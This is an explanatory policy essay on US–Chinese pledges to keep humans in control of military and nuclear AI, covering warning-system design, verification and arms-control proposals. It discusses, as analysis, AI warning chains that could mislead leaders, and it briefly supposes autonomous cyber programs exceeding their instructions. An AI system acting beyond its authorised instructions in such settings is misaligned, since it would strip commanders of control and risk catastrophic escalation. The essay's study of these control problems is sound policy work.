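In their accounts of the talks during Xi's September 2026 state visit to Washington, China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", and the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026) quotes both accounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* and notes that the new arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan therefore classes them as confidence-building measures (voluntary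 steps to reduce secrecy and improve communication) rather than arms control.

China confirmed the dialogue and the channel in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which says both concern "AI". The Trump administration prefers to call the same technology "super intelligence". If officials later took the American term literally, a small program that misread a radar echo might not count as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements still had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

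Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

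These three versions are not equivalent. The first would cover a program choosing a single target, but a commander could satisfy the last by approving a campaign once, before software picked thousands of targets. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) indicates that Trump and Xi also differ about rules for AI in general. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

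The 2026 understanding is broader than the 2024 promise because it also covers conventional war. Its wording is looser, though, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

| Promise | Final decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning and advice | Finding missiles and submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Covered | Covered where "critical to informing" the president | Not covered |
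| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Covered | Not mentioned | Not covered |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Covered if nuclear weapons are "relevant" | Not mentioned | Not covered |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent describes it | Covered as a major operation | Unclear | Not covered |

### How a person can approve a machine's mistake

Lin imagines a chain of AI programs that takes in satellite and radar data and gives the national leader a confident recommendation, with no other person involved. The leader would still decide, so the chain would technically satisfy a promise of human control. But everything the leader knew about the attack would have come from the programs.

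Requiring a person to approve a launch, like requiring two sensors to agree, reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. Suppose software detects 99 per cent of attacks, and an officer who checks its alarms rejects 90 per cent of the false ones and 2 per cent of the real ones. False alarms fall by nine-tenths, but missed attacks rise from 1 to about 3 per cent. This trade-off suits a country with submarines that can retaliate later. A Chinese planner who depends on silos and mainly fears a missed attack has more reason to keep the human check short.

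The officer in this example also needs information beyond the software's output to tell true alarms from false ones. Without it, the officer could halve the false alarms by rejecting half of all alarms at random, but would also miss half of all attacks.

A rule requiring human approval can't help when the software has dismissed an attack, because no alarm reaches anyone for approval. To guard against this, officers would have to regularly check the signals the software discarded. The American promise might require such checks, but the 2024 promise does not. Misleading summaries raise a similar problem. A president who reads that the launchers have left their bases can weigh the options carefully and still not know about the cloud over one of them.

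Lin argues that an AI program combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the American false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because the test data that caused it were designed to look like one. But this depends on where the program got its data. The simulation ran on NORAD's computers, while the radar sites showed no missiles. A program that read only NORAD's computers would have repeated their error, but one with a separate link to each radar could have detected that the radar data did not match. Pledges of human control do not require either design.

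### The search for missiles and submarines

The promises in the table cover the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not the search for targets, which can also serve a conventional war. The United States would keep every promise even if its software located every Chinese missile truck and submarine and the president personally ordered an attack on them. The promises therefore offer almost no reassurance to a Chinese leader who worries about a disarming strike, since a strike ordered by a person would be just as damaging as one ordered by a machine.

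AI used outside the nuclear forces can also raise nuclear risk. In another of Lin's scenarios, one country authorises an AI system to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve nuclear forces, the other country could see the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. The 2024 promise would not apply, but Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding probably would if both governments considered an attack on satellites a major military action.

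### Proposals for going further

The most detailed US–Chinese proposals come from a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published them in September 2026 in *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to AsiaOne, Sisson wants only humans to be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command network (NC3) or vital infrastructure. An autonomous program could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country attacked might not be able to tell whether the attack was deliberate. Jiang would also forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems autonomously.

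These rules would stop a machine from starting such an attack, but a person could still order one. Chinese engineers who found American code in a command network would have the same difficulty working out its purpose. A promise to leave NC3 alone entirely would give more reassurance but be harder to accept. Some of its radars and communications links also serve conventional forces, so each side would have to spare useful targets in a war.

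Jiang also wants both countries to define "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same words for different amounts of automation. Unofficial US–Chinese talks had not finished a shared glossary by October 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). The Chinese participants had begun to explain what they meant by "meaningful human control", a phrase the Americans did not use. The Pentagon's phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander could exercise judgment by setting a program's rules beforehand, whereas control suggests that someone can intervene while it runs.

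Some measures need no agreement with a rival. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States develop criteria for how and when to keep humans in the loop in all nuclear-related processes. Lin proposes five principles, which can be summarised as follows:

- Humans remain the most important element of nuclear command, and their role needs a clearer description than "in the loop".
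- The risk of an AI system depends on the forces and plans around it.
- International limits on AI in nuclear forces are unlikely, because nobody could verify them.
- Each country can reduce the risks from its own use of AI.
- AI can strengthen human control, for example by helping to check who gets access to nuclear weapons.

The fourth principle is the most useful for warning systems, because Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI safer. Lin's example of a lower-risk use is predicting when equipment will fail, which the table compares with judging whether an attack is under way.

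| Condition | Predicting equipment failure | Judging a missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Usually | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes | Only in part, such as detecting fires from space |
| People have time to review the answer | Usually days | Minutes |
| Engineers can check answers against the truth | Yes, by inspecting the part | For test launches, but not for a real nuclear attack |
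| Everything else works if the AI fails | Yes | If officers can still read each sensor separately |
| Something can limit the damage from a mistake | Yes, a spare part | Yes before a launch, but nobody can recall a missile |

Designers can do more about the fifth condition than about the others. If they keep a separate display for each sensor, officers can still do the two-sensor check if they lose the AI program. The fourth condition cannot be met without a nuclear war.

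Lin's second principle also bears on missile silos, because a false alarm, whether or not AI caused it, is less dangerous to a country without them. Lin takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silos. Daryl Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, goes further in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* and wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. He considers the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold anyone to account.

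Kimball also calls for a formal, ideally binding commitment to human control, regular reports by military officials on the AI they use in nuclear operations, and independent audits of that use. Audits could examine how much uncertainty a summary leaves out, which a promise about the launch decision would not reveal. Another proposal is to hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could stop a program from sending an order, but probably not from giving a person bad advice.

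Perry World House has started a project, led by Michael Horowitz and Fiona Cunningham, to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept. It argues that public concern about AI has created a political opening that traditional nuclear arms control lacks, and that people exaggerate how hard it is to regulate such a fast-changing technology. Armed forces take years to absorb new software, so an agreement reached now would still apply to systems entering service later. Because companies developed much of the technology, some testing standards are already public, and an agreement could refer to them without exposing a secret programme. These standards would mainly affect warning software and decision aids. They would do little to protect hidden missiles, because a well-tested tracking program threatens them more than a poor one.

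### What the other side could check

Satellites could count silos and submarines under the old arms control treaties, but they can't see what a computer is doing. Lin adds that on-site inspectors would have to read the code actually running, and that a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that any agreement limiting military AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable". This argument is persuasive for limits on software, but some useful measures depend on things outsiders can see.

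| Measure | Danger it would reduce | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Strict two-sensor rule | Launching on a false alarm | Almost nothing |
| Advance notice of test launches | Mistaking a test for an attack | Whether notice came before each launch |
| Warheads stored away from missiles | Launching on a false alarm | Some movements of warheads |
| No attacks on NC3 | Mistaking a conventional attack for a nuclear one | Physical attacks, but not all hidden code |
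| Hotline for AI incidents | Mistaking an accident for an attack | Whether anyone answers |
| Limits on tracking | Fear of a disarming strike | The number of satellites, but not the software |

A measure that nobody can check may still be worth adopting alone. If the United States keeps a strict two-sensor rule and China secretly has none, the rule still makes a mistaken American launch less likely. Limits on tracking are riskier to adopt alone. If the United States stopped following Chinese missile trucks while China secretly kept hunting American submarines, it would give up an advantage and get nothing in return.

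Advance notice of launches looks like the easiest agreement to reach, because it reveals little that satellites would not detect minutes later. China already has a regular notification arrangement with Russia. China also notified the United States before its 2024 Pacific missile test, and it carried out another test in July 2026. Under a standing agreement, notice would no longer depend on the current state of relations between China and the United States. The agreement would not help with a false alarm caused by faulty software when nothing had been launched.

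### Why the two governments hesitate

China has more reason than the United States to keep details of its nuclear forces secret, because its force is smaller and is protected partly by American uncertainty about where the missiles are and how quickly crews could fire them. Showing inspectors how a warning centre works, or which communication links carry launch orders, could reveal targets to American planners. Chinese officials also argue that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which is unlikely to have eased that suspicion.

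American planners have reasons to want to find Chinese missiles. If deterrence failed, every launcher destroyed on the ground could save an American or allied city. An American promise to defend Japan is also more believable if the United States could limit the damage from retaliation. The satellites that might track nuclear launchers also track conventional missiles aimed at American bases and ships, so a ban on following missile trucks would weaken the United States in the regional war it is trying to deter. AsiaOne reported that Bessent made a similar argument about AI in general, calling an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

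As the United States gets better at finding missiles, China has more to lose from openness, and China's secrecy in turn makes American planners less willing to give up surveillance. The pledge of human control over the final decision avoided this problem because it required neither side to reveal anything or give up a weapon.

The two governments also have few good ways to discuss these issues. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and Kimball finds that the Trump administration has since failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons. According to AsiaOne, China's foreign ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear weapons and missiles, while American responsibility is spread across several agencies. US officials proposed the incident channel in a meeting between Bessent and Chinese vice-premier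 He Lifeng. Economic officials can start such a channel, but in a missile alarm it would help only if it reached the officers on duty.

China and the United States already have a military hotline, but Chinese officials did not answer American calls on it when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. Jiang's proposed hotline for AI incidents would have the same weakness, and a line that takes days to answer can't correct a false alarm. It might still help in the weeks before one, when missile trucks leave their bases and each government is trying to work out what the other intends.
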